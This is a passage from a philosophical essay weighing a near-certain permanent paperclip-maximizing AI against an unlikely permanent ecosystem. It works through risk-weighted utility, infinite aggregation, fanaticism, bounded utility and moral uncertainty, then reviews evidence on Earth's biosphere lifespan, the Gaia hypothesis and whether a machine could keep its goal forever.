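Value = worse result + R(p) × (better result − worse result)

where p is the chance of the better result, and R is a function that turns this chance into a weight. If R(p) = p, the rule is the same as expected utility. A risk-averse person might use R(p) = p², so that a 50% chance of the better result gets only a 25% weight.

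Applying the rule here means replacing p_p and p_e with R(p_p) and R(p_e) in the condition for the paperclipper. At the commenter's odds, this favors the paperclipper, because its chance of permanence is close to certain and loses almost no weight, while the ecosystem's tiny chance loses nearly all of its weight. If the other three utilities stay at 0, 1 and 2, the permanent ecosystem has to be worth far more than it would without the rule for the ecosystem to be the better choice.

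| Risk function | Weight given to a 50% chance | Utility the permanent ecosystem must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| R(p) = p | 50% | 9,999 |
| R(p) = p^1.5 | about 35% | about 1 million |
| R(p) = p² | 25% | about 100 million |

If we instead set the permanent ecosystem's value at 100, a person who squares the chances chooses a 99.99% reliable paperclipper until the ecosystem's chance of survival passes about 10%. A risk-neutral person switches to the ecosystem at about 1%.

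Risk aversion can favor the ecosystem when the paperclipper is less likely to last. Suppose the paperclipper has a 60% chance of lasting forever, and the ecosystem still has 0.01%. With utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 100, the paperclipper has the higher expected utility, at 1.2 against 1.01. If a risk-averse person squares the chances, the paperclipper falls to 0.72 and the ecosystem stays just above 1. The paperclipper does worse under risk aversion because it has a 40% chance of being finite, which is the worst of the four outcomes.

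Which system a risk-averse person should prefer therefore depends on whether the main danger is that the paperclipper is unreliable or that the ecosystem is unlikely to succeed. The two results that needed no exact numbers still hold because both ordinary expected utility and Buchak's rule respect stochastic dominance, as Easwaran shows.

The source of the utilities also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to an even chance of two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gives both drinkers utilities in which the second cup adds less than the first. The second drinker's utilities therefore already reflect a dislike of risk, and applying p² to them would count that dislike twice.

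### Objections to weighting risk this way

The usual objection to Buchak's rule is that it violates the sure-thing principle, a relative of the independence condition. Under this principle, if two choices lead to the same result in some circumstance, that circumstance shouldn't affect which is better.

Suppose a paperclipper has a 65% chance of lasting forever and the ecosystem is certain to die out after a billion years. With the first set of utilities, a person who squares the chances values the paperclipper at about 0.85 and the ecosystem at 1, so they choose the ecosystem. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that the controls are broken and a permanent paperclipper will result whatever they pick. Choosing the paperclipper is then worth about 1.86 and choosing the ecosystem 1.81, so the person's preference reverses because of a case in which their choice makes no difference.

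The person could check the controls before choosing. But if the controls were working, they would pick the ecosystem, so checking leaves them with the plan they now value at 1.81. They would therefore give up a small amount to avoid learning whether the controls work.

Briggs's (2015) review of the book, *Risk and Rationality*, explains Buchak's reply. Someone who settles on a plan and sticks to it can learn the truth without being exploited. Someone who expects to change their mind isn't irrational to avoid the information, because they can't count on themselves to check the controls and still choose the paperclipper. This may be enough to make the rule rational, but a person can still be better off, by their own standards, not knowing whether their choice matters, and that is a real drawback.

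It is also unclear whether risk aversion affects how good a gamble is or only which gamble a person may choose. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) describes two policies for two risk-averse people, Ann and Bob. The first gives Ann a small benefit for certain and Bob a 1% chance of a large one. The second gives Ann a 98% chance of the small benefit, a 1% chance of the large one and a 1% chance of nothing, and it gives Bob a 2% chance of the small benefit.

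Buchak's rule allows both of them to prefer the first policy. But the details can be arranged so that each policy gives a 1% chance that one person gets the large benefit and the other the small one, and a 99% chance that one gets the small benefit and the other nothing. The policies differ only in who gets what, so an impartial observer should consider them equally good. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the most promising response is to deny that people's preferences about risk reflect what is best for them.

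If they are right, a risk-averse person may be entitled to choose the nearly certain paperclipper even when the ecosystem is the better gamble. That choice would be poor evidence of which gamble is better.

When a choice affects other people, Buchak and Pettigrew also give special weight to the attitudes of those who are more risk-averse. Pettigrew imagines a climber leading a roped group of eight up a dangerous mountain when three of them would rather turn back. He thinks the leader should descend. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that a duty not to impose serious risks without consent explains that verdict just as well. They add that the approach fails when a choice determines who will exist, and therefore which attitudes to risk people will have.

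The choice between the ecosystem and the paperclipper is of that kind, but trilobites presumably had no attitude to risk. A paperclipper might have one if its designers gave it a rule for gambling with paperclips. It would be strange to let that rule decide whether the machine should exist, so we can use only the risk attitude of the person choosing.

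## What happens if permanence has infinite value

The calculations with survival chances gave all four outcomes finite utilities. Summing the yearly values without discounting gives both permanent outcomes, the ecosystem and the paperclipper, an infinite total. Even if a year of the ecosystem is worth 100 units and a year of the paperclipper 1 unit, neither total is larger. The two outcomes therefore tie, although the ecosystem is a hundred times better in every year.

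The odds also stop mattering, because any nonzero chance of an infinite total has an infinite expected value, whether the chance is 0.01% or 99.99%. Someone comparing the two systems by expected value will therefore find them equal at the commenter's odds and at any others that give both systems some chance of lasting forever.

The philosopher Mark Nelson turned this into an objection to utilitarianism in his 1991 article "Utilitarian Eschatology". If the future is endless and happiness never runs out, every action leads to the same infinite total, so utilitarianism gives no basis for choosing between them. Nelson argued that utilitarians are therefore committed to the strange prediction that all pleasure and pain must one day end for good or dwindle forever.

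An infinitely large universe causes the same trouble. Bostrom explains in *Infinite Ethics* that a person can add or remove only a finite amount of good, which leaves an infinite total unchanged. By this reasoning, it makes no difference whether we cause or prevent another holocaust, and he concludes that we shouldn't accept a theory with that implication.

One simple fix is to choose the option with the best chance of an infinite payoff. In *Infinite utility*, an online post about Pascal's wager, Bostrom (1998) wrote that he would definitely prefer a 50% chance of heaven to a 1% chance, even though both have infinite expected utility. But this rule leaves out quality, so at the commenter's odds it favors the paperclipper however little paperclips are worth. If the two systems are equally resilient, it gives no reason to prefer either one.

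### Comparing running totals

Overtaking avoids comparing infinities by comparing how much value each outcome has accumulated by a given time. One outcome is better if, after some time, its total is always higher. Economists developed the rule for theories of growth, and *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) cites 1965 papers by Atsumi and von Weizsäcker. According to *Landesman Reviews Vallentyne*, the philosopher Peter Vallentyne independently arrived at a similar rule while defending utilitarianism. He and Shelly Kagan later extended the approach to other kinds of infinite worlds.

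After t years the permanent ecosystem has accumulated 100t units and the permanent paperclipper t units, so the ecosystem is ahead from the start and its lead keeps growing. As before, the permanent paperclipper passes the finite ecosystem's total after 100 billion years. The order from best to worst is permanent ecosystem, permanent paperclipper, finite ecosystem, finite paperclipper.

This is the commenter's ranking, and it follows from overtaking as long as a year of paperclips has some positive value.

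### Running totals when survival is uncertain

The natural extension to gambles is to compare expected running totals. Measure t in billions of years and quality in value per billion years, and suppose again that a system which isn't permanent lasts exactly a billion years. For any t greater than 1, the expected totals are

Ecosystem = p_e × q_e × t + (1 − p_e) × q_e

Paperclipper = p_p × q_p × t + (1 − p_p) × q_p

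The first part of each line grows as long as time goes on, and the second never changes. In the long run the winner is therefore the system whose survival chance multiplied by its quality is larger. The paperclipper wins if

q_p/q_e > p_e/p_p

At the commenter's odds, the right-hand side is 0.0001/0.9999, or 1/9,999. If the two sides are exactly equal, the ecosystem is the better outcome because its advantage from the first billion years remains.

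Now let q_e be 1 and q_p be 0.01. The paperclipper catches up when

0.009999t + 0.000001 = 0.0001t + 0.9999

which gives t = 0.999899/0.009899, or about 101 billion years. Other qualities give very different waits.

| Paperclipper's quality, relative to the ecosystem's | Time until its expected total catches up |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 10 billion years |
| 1% | about 101 billion years |
| 0.1% | about 1.1 trillion years |
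| 0.02% | about 10 trillion years |
| 0.01% | never |

The odds matter again, and so does quality. If the two systems are equally resilient, p_e/p_p is 1 and the ecosystem is the better choice, as it was with finite utilities. But the value of the finite outcomes matters only in a tie, since any lead from the first billion years eventually becomes negligible. If q_p is 0.02% of q_e, a person who follows this rule has to accept an option whose expected total is lower than the alternative's for 10 trillion years.

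### A gamble that can only make things worse

Rules that use expected running totals average the possible results at each time and then add up the averages. *Infinite aggregation and risk* (Wilkinson 2020) gives a case where such rules fail badly.

In a hypothetical case, humanity will last forever and has discovered a new source of energy. The source brings great benefits for a limited time, then pollution that harms people less and less but never goes away. Nobody knows how long the source will take to start working, but the longer the delay, the longer the benefits last. The harm fades so slowly that its total is infinite however long the delay, so every possible result of using the source is worse than leaving it alone.

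Wilkinson chooses the numbers, however, so that everyone gains on average. The first person has a half chance of gaining 2 units, for an average gain of 1. The second has a quarter chance of gaining 2 units and a half chance of losing half a unit, for an average gain of 0.25. A rule that adds up these averages therefore recommends the energy source, even though using it is certain to turn out worse.

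Wilkinson finds it undeniable that a gamble is worse if all its possible results are worse. He proposes comparing the differences between outcomes. The first step here is to rank the four outcomes from worst to best and measure how much better each is than the one before. Replacing the finite ecosystem with the permanent paperclipper adds q_p a year forever, apart from a finite loss at the beginning. Replacing the permanent paperclipper with the permanent ecosystem adds q_e − q_p a year forever, which is 99 times as much if q_p is 1% of q_e.

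At the commenter's odds, the paperclipper is 99.98 percentage points more likely to reach at least the first of these steps, and the ecosystem is 0.01 points more likely to reach the second. Multiplying each advantage by the size of the step gives 99.98 for the paperclipper and 0.99 for the ecosystem. The step from the finite paperclipper to the finite ecosystem is finite, so it can't affect the result. The two sides balance when q_p/q_e is 1/9,999, the same threshold as before. The energy case is a good reason to reject expected running totals as a general rule, but it doesn't change the conclusion about the paperclipper.

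### Unranked pairs and the order of counting

Overtaking can't rank every pair of endless futures. Suppose one ecosystem flourishes in year 1, in years 4 and 5, in years 8 and 9, and so on, while another flourishes only in the years when the first doesn't. The first is one good year ahead after year 1, one behind after year 3 and one ahead again after year 5. The lead keeps changing in this way, so neither ecosystem ever stays ahead for good.

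Complete rankings of the kind Svensson showed to be possible can't be used in practice, because *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* reports a series of proofs that nobody can explicitly describe one. Any usable rule therefore leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. These gaps don't affect the four outcomes, because each system has constant quality while it lasts.

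The verdict can also depend on the order in which value is counted. Cain (1995), in *Infinite utility*, objects that one action can produce more total utility than another up to every point in time, yet be worse for each individual involved. For example, an endless line of trilobites could live in one of two futures. In the first, one hatches every year and has a life worth 1 unit. In the second, the same trilobites hatch three years apart and have lives worth 2 units. After 300 years the running totals are 300 and 200, and the first future stays ahead forever, even though every trilobite is better off in the second.

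Someone who counts year by year will choose the first future, and someone who counts trilobite by trilobite will choose the second. Philosophers disagree about which way of counting is right. Amanda Askell has defended counting by persons, while Wilkinson has argued in other work for counting by positions in space and time.

This is a serious problem for overtaking as a theory of what makes futures good for their inhabitants. It matters less here, since no trilobite lives in the paperclip future and so inhabitants can't be matched across the two futures. The two futures share the same years, and counting them in any order gives the same result. The permanent paperclipper falls behind the finite ecosystem by a finite amount in the first billion years and gains in every year after that.

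### Treating all times alike

The principle behind summation, that the date of a year is irrelevant, can conflict in an endless future with Arrow's sensitivity condition, which counts a future as improved if it gets better at some time and never worse. Vallentyne (2001), in *Infinity in ethics*, shows this with sequences of 0s and 1s. If a world's yearly value is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, raising only the first year's value gives 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The new world is better in one year and worse in none. But both worlds contain infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s, so the new one is the old one with its years rearranged, and it is no better if the order of the years makes no difference.

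Overtaking satisfies the principle about improvements. It also satisfies a weaker kind of neutrality, because swapping any finite number of years doesn't change the running totals once all the swapped years have passed. Neutrality fails only for rearrangements that move infinitely many years.

Full neutrality seems the right part to give up, because it doesn't account for how common the good years are. Suppose one permanent ecosystem is alive every second year and dormant in between, and another is alive only one year in a thousand. Both have infinitely many living and dormant years, so they are equally good under full neutrality. Yet in the long run, the first accumulates 500 times as much value. If a living year is worth 100 units, the second averages 0.1 units a year, less than a paperclipper worth 1 unit every year.

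### A tiny chance of permanence

Overtaking gives sensible answers when both systems have a real chance of lasting forever. Its result is harder to accept when one system certainly won't last forever and the other almost certainly won't.

Suppose the ecosystem is certain to live for a billion years and then die out. The paperclipper has a one in a trillion chance of running forever and otherwise breaks at once, producing nothing. Its expected total grows by a trillionth of a unit a year, but that growth never stops, and the total passes the ecosystem's 100 billion units after 10²³ years. With a smaller chance, this would take longer but still happen. So under overtaking, we should give up a certain billion years of trilobites for a machine that will almost certainly produce nothing.

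The problem also arises with finite payoffs. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years with 99.9% of that probability, and continues in the same way. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and adds hardly any risk. After 50,000 trades, the person dies that night, holding a ticket that had a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of giving 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

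Every theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a reckless theory, every trade in the series is worth making, so a sure thing is always worth giving up for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. On a timid theory, at least one trade is not worth making, however much larger the new prize is. On a non-transitive theory, every trade is worth making, but the last ticket is not better than the first.

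The series resembles the spectrum argument about quality, but nobody can reply that the contents change in kind along the way. As Beckstead and Thomas note, probability has a well-established numerical structure with no natural boundary between high and low.

### The case for accepting tiny chances

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues for the reckless answer, which he calls fanaticism, by showing what follows from rejecting it. Anyone who rejects it must turn down attractive trades like the devil's. They must also either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or treat absurdly small differences in probability as decisive. Their choices will also depend on remote events they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

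His conclusion has practical consequences. Harris, in *Summary*, illustrates them with a choice between spending £1,500 on mosquito nets, which would very likely save a life, and giving it to a project to simulate brains so that valuable life might continue indefinitely. The project is probably physically impossible, but on the fanatical view it can still be the better use of the money.

Recklessness causes problems even if every system eventually fails. Suppose an ecosystem has a half chance of lasting 2 billion years, a quarter chance of lasting 4 billion, an eighth chance of lasting 8 billion, and so on. It is certain to die out, but each possibility adds another billion years to its expected lifespan, which is therefore infinite. This is a version of the St Petersburg gamble. Under summation, the gamble is better than any finite lifespan, including the one the ecosystem turns out to have.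 A person who learned that their ecosystem would last a trillion years, or any other finite number, would want to exchange it for a new gamble of the same kind.

Beckstead and Thomas show that all reckless theories have a problem like this, whether or not they use expected value. They must deny one of two very plausible principles. The first is that a gamble is better than another if it is better than every possible result of the other. The second is that a gamble is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. (Overtaking at least gives a definite answer if the alternative is a permanent paperclipper. The ecosystem's expected lifespan up to a given date grows by only a billion years each time the elapsed time doubles, and at 1% quality the paperclipper catches up after about 1.1 trillion years.)

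Reckless theories also lead to what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession, in which any chance of an infinite payoff is better than any finite payoff. They imagine a civilization that is rightly very confident that infinite value is impossible. It can spend its resources on an extremely good but finite utopia or on research into infinite payoffs. An obsessed civilization would probably choose the research and continue even as success seemed less likely, since it might never become completely certain of failure.

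Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if the tiny chances on different sides cancelled out exactly in every case, and the four outcomes support him. Nobody can be completely certain that the ecosystem will die out, so it too has a tiny chance of permanence. If that chance is one in 10 trillion and the paperclipper's is one in a trillion, the ecosystem is the better choice at 1% quality, because its chance is a tenth as large but its years are a hundred times as good. If the ecosystem's chance is one in a quadrillion, the paperclipper is the better choice. The choice then depends on the ratio of two probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

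### Ignoring very small chances

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes that we treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He argues that maximizing expected utility will sometimes make people very likely to end up needlessly poor and close to death. On his view, a one-in-a-trillion chance of endless paperclips gives no reason to sacrifice the trilobites.

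At the commenter's odds, ignoring small chances can also help the paperclipper. If we ignore chances below 0.1%, we drop both the ecosystem's 0.01% chance of permanence and the paperclipper's 0.01% chance of failure. We are then comparing an ecosystem that is certain to be finite with a paperclipper that is certain to be permanent, and under overtaking the paperclipper wins for any positive q_p, even one far below 1/9,999 of q_e. Someone who adopts this policy to protect the ecosystem may therefore be discarding the best argument for it, which is the ecosystem's small chance of permanence. If we ignore only chances below one in a million, both chances count and the 1/9,999 threshold applies again.

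The policy also depends on how finely we describe the possibilities. An ecosystem might have a 50% chance of dying out within a billion years, but the chance that it dies out in any particular second is tiny. If we list the seconds separately, we ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas repair the idea by ignoring only a gamble's extreme results, which are so good or so bad that the chance of doing at least that well or that badly is below the threshold. These extremes can still break ties.

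This version doesn't depend on the description, but it produces strange results near the threshold. Suppose one option has a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold, and another has a chance of creating one life that is two trillionths of a percent higher. The first option would be no better than the second. The policy also still allows long shots. If the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize is better than any certain good, which seems hardly less reckless.

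### Limiting utility

An upper limit on utility has more precise effects. If no outcome can have more than ten times the utility of the finite ecosystem, then no gamble with less than a 10% chance of doing any good can be better than having that ecosystem for certain. The limit might reflect a ceiling on value itself, which some critics of summation accept on grounds of quality, or it might reflect an aversion to risk in someone who thinks value has no ceiling. The objections apply in both cases.

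Suppose the limit on utility covers everything good that ever exists. If a remote galaxy has already had long ages of wonderful life, utility is close to its maximum, and a billion years of trilobites here would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas similarly argue that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty doesn't become trivial just because many great things happened long ago in galaxies we can't reach.

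A limit can also give too much weight to very small losses. In one example, a person chooses between two bets on a fair coin. Heads gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on the first bet and 10⁸⁰ on the other. Tails gives an hour of misery on the first bet and an hour and one second on the other. If the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is already close enough to the limit, the extra second of misery outweighs all the additional happy years.

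Limiting utility can also lead people to favor long shots. In one example, the inhabitants of a utopia have good records showing that the past was excellent, but they can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. They can choose a modest benefit for everyone alive, received only if the records are true, or a similar benefit for a few people, received only if the conspiracy is real. If the records are true, the world is already so close to the upper limit on utility that helping everyone adds almost nothing. A person with limited utility might therefore choose the benefit for the few, even though they will almost certainly never receive it.

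Beckstead and Thomas have a further argument against every timid theory. It starts with a rescue that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first change makes a successful rescue save 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 the rest of the time, which seems much better. The second raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller to 998, which seems better again. After 1,000 such changes, the rescue has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A defender of a timid theory can say that this is no better than the original 10% chance, but must then identify a change in the series that wasn't an improvement, even though each one multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller by only one.

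A limit on value still seems to have more tolerable drawbacks than a reckless theory when the choice is between a certain finite ecosystem and a one in a trillion chance of a paperclipper. The strangest implications of a limit involve people near the limit or events in other galaxies, whereas a reckless theory implies giving up the trilobites in this very choice.

### A small credence in summation

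Someone who finds summation unlikely may still be unable to dismiss it. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, on a popular view about moral uncertainty, even the smallest credence in an unlimited theory makes a person reckless.

On this view, we treat uncertainty about which theory of value is correct in the same way as uncertainty about facts, by maximizing expected utility. The argument also assumes that if every theory a person takes seriously ranks one gamble at least as high as another, so should the person, and that the preference should be strict if one of the theories ranks it higher. A theorem by John Harsanyi then implies that the person's own utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions:

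u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Every weight α is positive. If just one of the utilities on the right has no upper limit, the sum has none either.

Suppose someone has 99% credence in the earlier ceiling with τ at 10 billion years, which made the finite ecosystem worth 0.95 and an extremely long-lived paperclipper about 0.1. The other 1% goes to summation, under which a billion years of the ecosystem is worth 1 and a billion years of the paperclipper 0.01. Weighted by credence, the ceiling favors the ecosystem by about 0.84, and summation makes up that difference once the paperclipper lasts about 8.5 trillion years. If the credence in summation is only one in a million, this takes about 85 quadrillion years. A permanent paperclipper lasts longer than that, so it ranks above the ecosystem in both cases.

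These figures assume that a unit means the same thing under both theories, which is hard to justify. But the argument doesn't depend on this assumption, because a different exchange rate changes how long the paperclipper must last, and any positive weight eventually gives the same answer.

One reply is to reject expected utility for this kind of uncertainty. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend acting on the theory one finds most likely, so a person with 99% credence in the ceiling would choose the ecosystem. This avoids the takeover, but it makes the choice depend on how we count theories. Under this rule, someone with 40% credence in the ceiling and 60% in summation should choose the paperclipper. If they split the 60% equally among three versions of summation that differ slightly about q_p, the ceiling becomes the most likely theory and they should choose the ecosystem.

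Others deny that there are any interesting rules about how to act under moral uncertainty. They may say that if the ceiling is correct, the finite ecosystem is better, whatever doubts a person has. This keeps summation from determining the choice, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know whether the ceiling is correct. Beckstead and Thomas leave the matter open and allow that their argument may count against the popular view of moral uncertainty rather than in favor of recklessness.

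The argument is also weaker for paperclips than for happy lives, because it assumes that the payoff is good, or at least limited in how bad it can be, on every theory considered. Some people think a paperclipper is worse than nothing. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a version of summation on which each year of paperclips is worth 1 unit, and 20% in a version on which it is worth −1. If the two versions use the same scale, each additional year lowers the expected total by 0.1 units. The possibility that summation is true still dominates the choice, but it now counts against the machine.

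## How long an ecosystem or a paperclipper could last

The paperclipper's 99.99% chance of survival and the ecosystem's 0.01% are claims about the physical world, so evidence can count for or against them. Climate scientists have estimated how much longer Earth will support complex life, writers on AI have argued about how long a machine could pursue one goal, and physicists have asked whether anything can go on forever.

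### What permanence requires

A constant hazard rate rules out permanence, so a system with any chance of lasting forever must become safer as it ages. How much safer depends on H, the sum of its hazard rates over all time:

Survival chance = e^(−H), where H = ∫₀^∞ h(t) dt

If the cumulative hazard H is infinite, the chance of lasting forever is zero, and H can be infinite even when the hazard rate falls towards zero. Suppose a system's hazard rate at age t is 1/t. At any age, it has an even chance of surviving to twice that age. Its hazard rate keeps falling as it gets older, but to last forever it would have to double its age infinitely many times, and the chance of that is zero.

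A hazard rate that shrinks by a fixed proportion each year falls fast enough to leave some chance of lasting forever. If h(t) = h₀e^(−kt), where h₀ is the starting rate and k is the speed of the fall, then the total risk H is h₀/k and the survival chance is e^(−h₀/k). That chance is 99.99% when h₀/k is about 0.0001, and 0.01% when h₀/k is about 9.2. Under the commenter's odds, the ecosystem's total risk is therefore about 92,000 times the machine's.

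| Starting hazard rate per year | Halving time for a 99.99% survival chance | Halving time for a 0.01% survival chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 25 days | 6,400 years |
| 1 in a million | 69 years | 6.4 million years |
| 1 in a billion | 69,000 years | 6.4 billion years |

Even the ecosystem's 0.01% is a strong assumption, because it requires the hazard rate to keep halving forever. A single risk that never shrinks would rule it out, even a disaster with a one in a trillion chance each year.

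A good record can't show that the hazard rate is falling in the way permanence requires. A machine that has run for a million years without failing probably doesn't have a hazard rate of one in 100,000 a year. But its record fits a constant rate of one in a billion a year as well as a rate falling to zero, and only the falling rate gives any chance of permanence.

### How long Earth's ecosystem has left

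In the thought experiment, the finite ecosystem ends after a billion years, when its sun engulfs the solar system. For a planet like ours, that would happen several billion years later. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on how long a society run by AI could last, says that the Sun should consume Earth in 7 to 8 billion years. It estimates that all eukaryotic life, including every plant and animal, will end 1 to 2 billion years from now.

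Life ends so much earlier because the Sun is slowly getting brighter. Extra warmth speeds up the weathering of silicate rocks, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air. This limits the warming, but it also leaves less carbon dioxide for plants, which need it to live. In 1982, James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that carbon dioxide would fall too low for most plants in 100 million years. Ken Caldeira and James Kasting revised this in 1992, using a better climate model and allowing for C4 plants, such as maize, which need much less carbon dioxide. They found that C4 plants could survive for at least another 0.9 billion years if carbon dioxide was the limit, or 1.5 billion if heat was.

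The lower figure became a common assumption. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), for example, uses 0.9 billion years as the time left for intelligent life to evolve on Earth. Once carbon dioxide drops below about 10 parts per million, C4 plants die, and food chains and the oxygen supply collapse. Mammals and birds are the first animals to die out because they need the most oxygen.

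Trilobites lived in the sea, so losing oxygen would matter more to them than losing maize. In *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, Ozaki and Reinhard (2021) ran a model of climate and the chemistry of air, oceans and rocks many times with varying assumptions. On average, oxygen stayed above 1% of its present level for another 1.08 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.14 billion. It then fell sharply, most probably before Earth lost its water, to levels like those before oxygen first built up in the air. Many animals need far more than 1% of today's oxygen, so they would probably die out somewhat earlier.

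Newer models predict that land plants will survive longer than earlier models did. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024), by Graham and colleagues, combines simple models of climate, weathering and plant growth. If weathering responds only weakly to temperature, as recent data suggest, the fall in carbon dioxide slows and temporarily reverses. Plants then have enough carbon dioxide to last about another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, until heat stops photosynthesis.

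That result could have depended on what the model left out, such as seafloor weathering, which also removes carbon dioxide, and random swings in the gas released by volcanoes. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) adds both and finds that neither is likely to make much difference. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model and reached similar dates. With weak weathering, Earth becomes too hot for most land plants (above 50°C) after 1.68 billion years and for all of them (above 65°C) after 1.87 billion.

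The agreement on heat is encouraging, but all three results depend on how weathering responds to temperature and carbon dioxide. If plants last longer, oxygen may too, since Ozaki and Reinhard modelled a future in which carbon dioxide runs short. One to two billion years is a reasonable range for the finite ecosystem, so the thought experiment's lifespan is roughly right, though the reason it gives is wrong. Doubling that lifespan to two billion years would only double the time a paperclipper needs to catch up under summation.

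The cause of the ending matters more for the paperclipper. A star engulfing the planet would end both systems together, but paperclips would survive a shortage of carbon dioxide or oxygen. They would also survive a temperature of 65°C, since steel melts at around 1,400 to 1,500°C. A paperclipper that never left Earth could therefore last perhaps 7 billion years longer than the animals. If a year of paperclips is worth 1% of a year of the ecosystem, the extra time raises the finite paperclipper's total value from 1% of the finite ecosystem's to about 8%, and the ranking stays the same.

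Actual trilobites lasted roughly 270 million years, well short of a billion. They appear in the fossil record about 521 million years ago and disappear in the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago. Other animals then took over the seafloor. An ecosystem can outlive any of its members, so someone who values the finite ecosystem for its trilobites in particular should probably count only the years with trilobites.

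### Whether living planets regulate themselves

The commenter in *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* put the permanent ecosystem on a "self-sustaining gaia planet". The name comes from the Gaia hypothesis, which James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed in the 1970s. According to the hypothesis, living things and their surroundings together keep Earth fit for life. If so, an ecosystem might have a low hazard rate because it corrects its own disturbances.

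Lovelock and Andrew Watson showed how this could work in 1983 with Daisyworld, a model planet with only dark and pale daisies. Dark daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, while pale ones reflect it and cool them. As the model's sun brightens, pale daisies spread, and the temperature stays almost level for a very long time. This stability results from which daisies grow best, without any built-in goal of keeping the temperature steady.

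Critics of the Gaia hypothesis such as Richard Dawkins and W. Ford Doolittle objected that natural selection favors whatever helps an organism leave descendants, even if it harms the planet. The paleontologist Peter Ward has argued that life more often harms itself, and many geologists suspect that the first oxygen-producing bacteria helped freeze much of the planet over two billion years ago. Defenders point out that Earth has stayed habitable for more than three billion years. But anyone who can ask why a planet stayed habitable must live on one that did, so we would see the same record whether Earth had strong safeguards or was just lucky.

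Toby Tyrrell, an Earth system scientist, tried to separate these explanations in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable* (2020). He simulated 100,000 planets with randomly chosen feedbacks, some of which steadied the temperature while others made it run away. Each planet also faced a slow push towards heat or cold, and random shocks such as asteroid impacts. Tyrrell ran each planet 100 times, with every run covering up to three billion years. The same planets would stay habitable every time if feedbacks alone decided the outcome, whereas no planet would do much better than another if it were all luck.

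About 8,700 planets stayed habitable at least once. Most did so in fewer than 10 of their 100 runs, and only one did so in all 100. So good feedbacks helped a great deal, but nearly every planet that survived also needed luck. Tyrrell made up the feedbacks at random, and the exact percentages depend on how he did it, so his results are better evidence that luck matters than of how much it matters.

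To give a sense of scale, suppose a planet has a 50% chance of staying habitable for three billion years, a higher chance than most of the successful planets had. If its hazard rate stays constant, its chance of still being habitable falls to 0.01% after about 40 billion years, a negligible time compared with forever.

In practice, the hazard rate would rise. Daisyworld's temperature regulation collapses suddenly once its sun becomes too bright for pale daisies to offset. On Earth, the weathering of rocks helps keep the planet cool by removing carbon dioxide from the air, but it may eventually leave too little for plants to survive. Feedbacks on a planet's surface can delay the effects of a changing star, but they can't supply the new source of energy that a permanent ecosystem would need when the star dies.

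### Whether a machine would keep its goal

A paperclipper, unlike an ecosystem, can fail by carrying on with a different goal. Participants in the thread disagreed about whether this would happen. One expected a paperclipper to spread so widely that its parts would need some independence, and their goals would mutate over eons. Another replied that properly stored digital data doesn't mutate. The machine could keep backups of its goal and check them with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does.

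Someone objected that the machine might never research cryptography, because it might decide its time was better spent making paperclips. A further reply was that it wouldn't need cryptography, which protects data against enemies. Accidental damage calls only for error correction, which means storing extra information so that a damaged message can be repaired. Hard drives and DVDs rely on error correction, and DNA has a natural version of it. Any agent that builds advanced computers would probably discover it, whatever its goal.

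The arithmetic supports this last reply. Suppose a machine keeps ten copies of its goal in different places. Each copy has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, independently of the others, and the machine replaces lost copies at the end of the year. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If the number of copies stays fixed, this chance is the same every year, so the goal will eventually be lost. But if the machine adds one copy each time its age grows tenfold, the chance that it ever loses them all is about 10⁻¹⁹. After 10¹⁰⁰ years, it would need 110 copies.

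This is by far the best argument that a machine has a real chance of lasting forever, but it depends entirely on the assumption that the copies fail independently. Keeping 110 copies in the same place does not make a disaster that destroys them all at once any less likely.

Keeping the text of a goal intact is also easier than continuing to act on it. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, stresses that error correction can't prevent changes that come from correct processing. An AI has to learn about the world, and learning may shift its goals if they are mixed in with the rest of its thinking, as people's goals seem to be. A goal also relies on other concepts, so a machine that revises its understanding of physics may have to decide again what counts as a paperclip.

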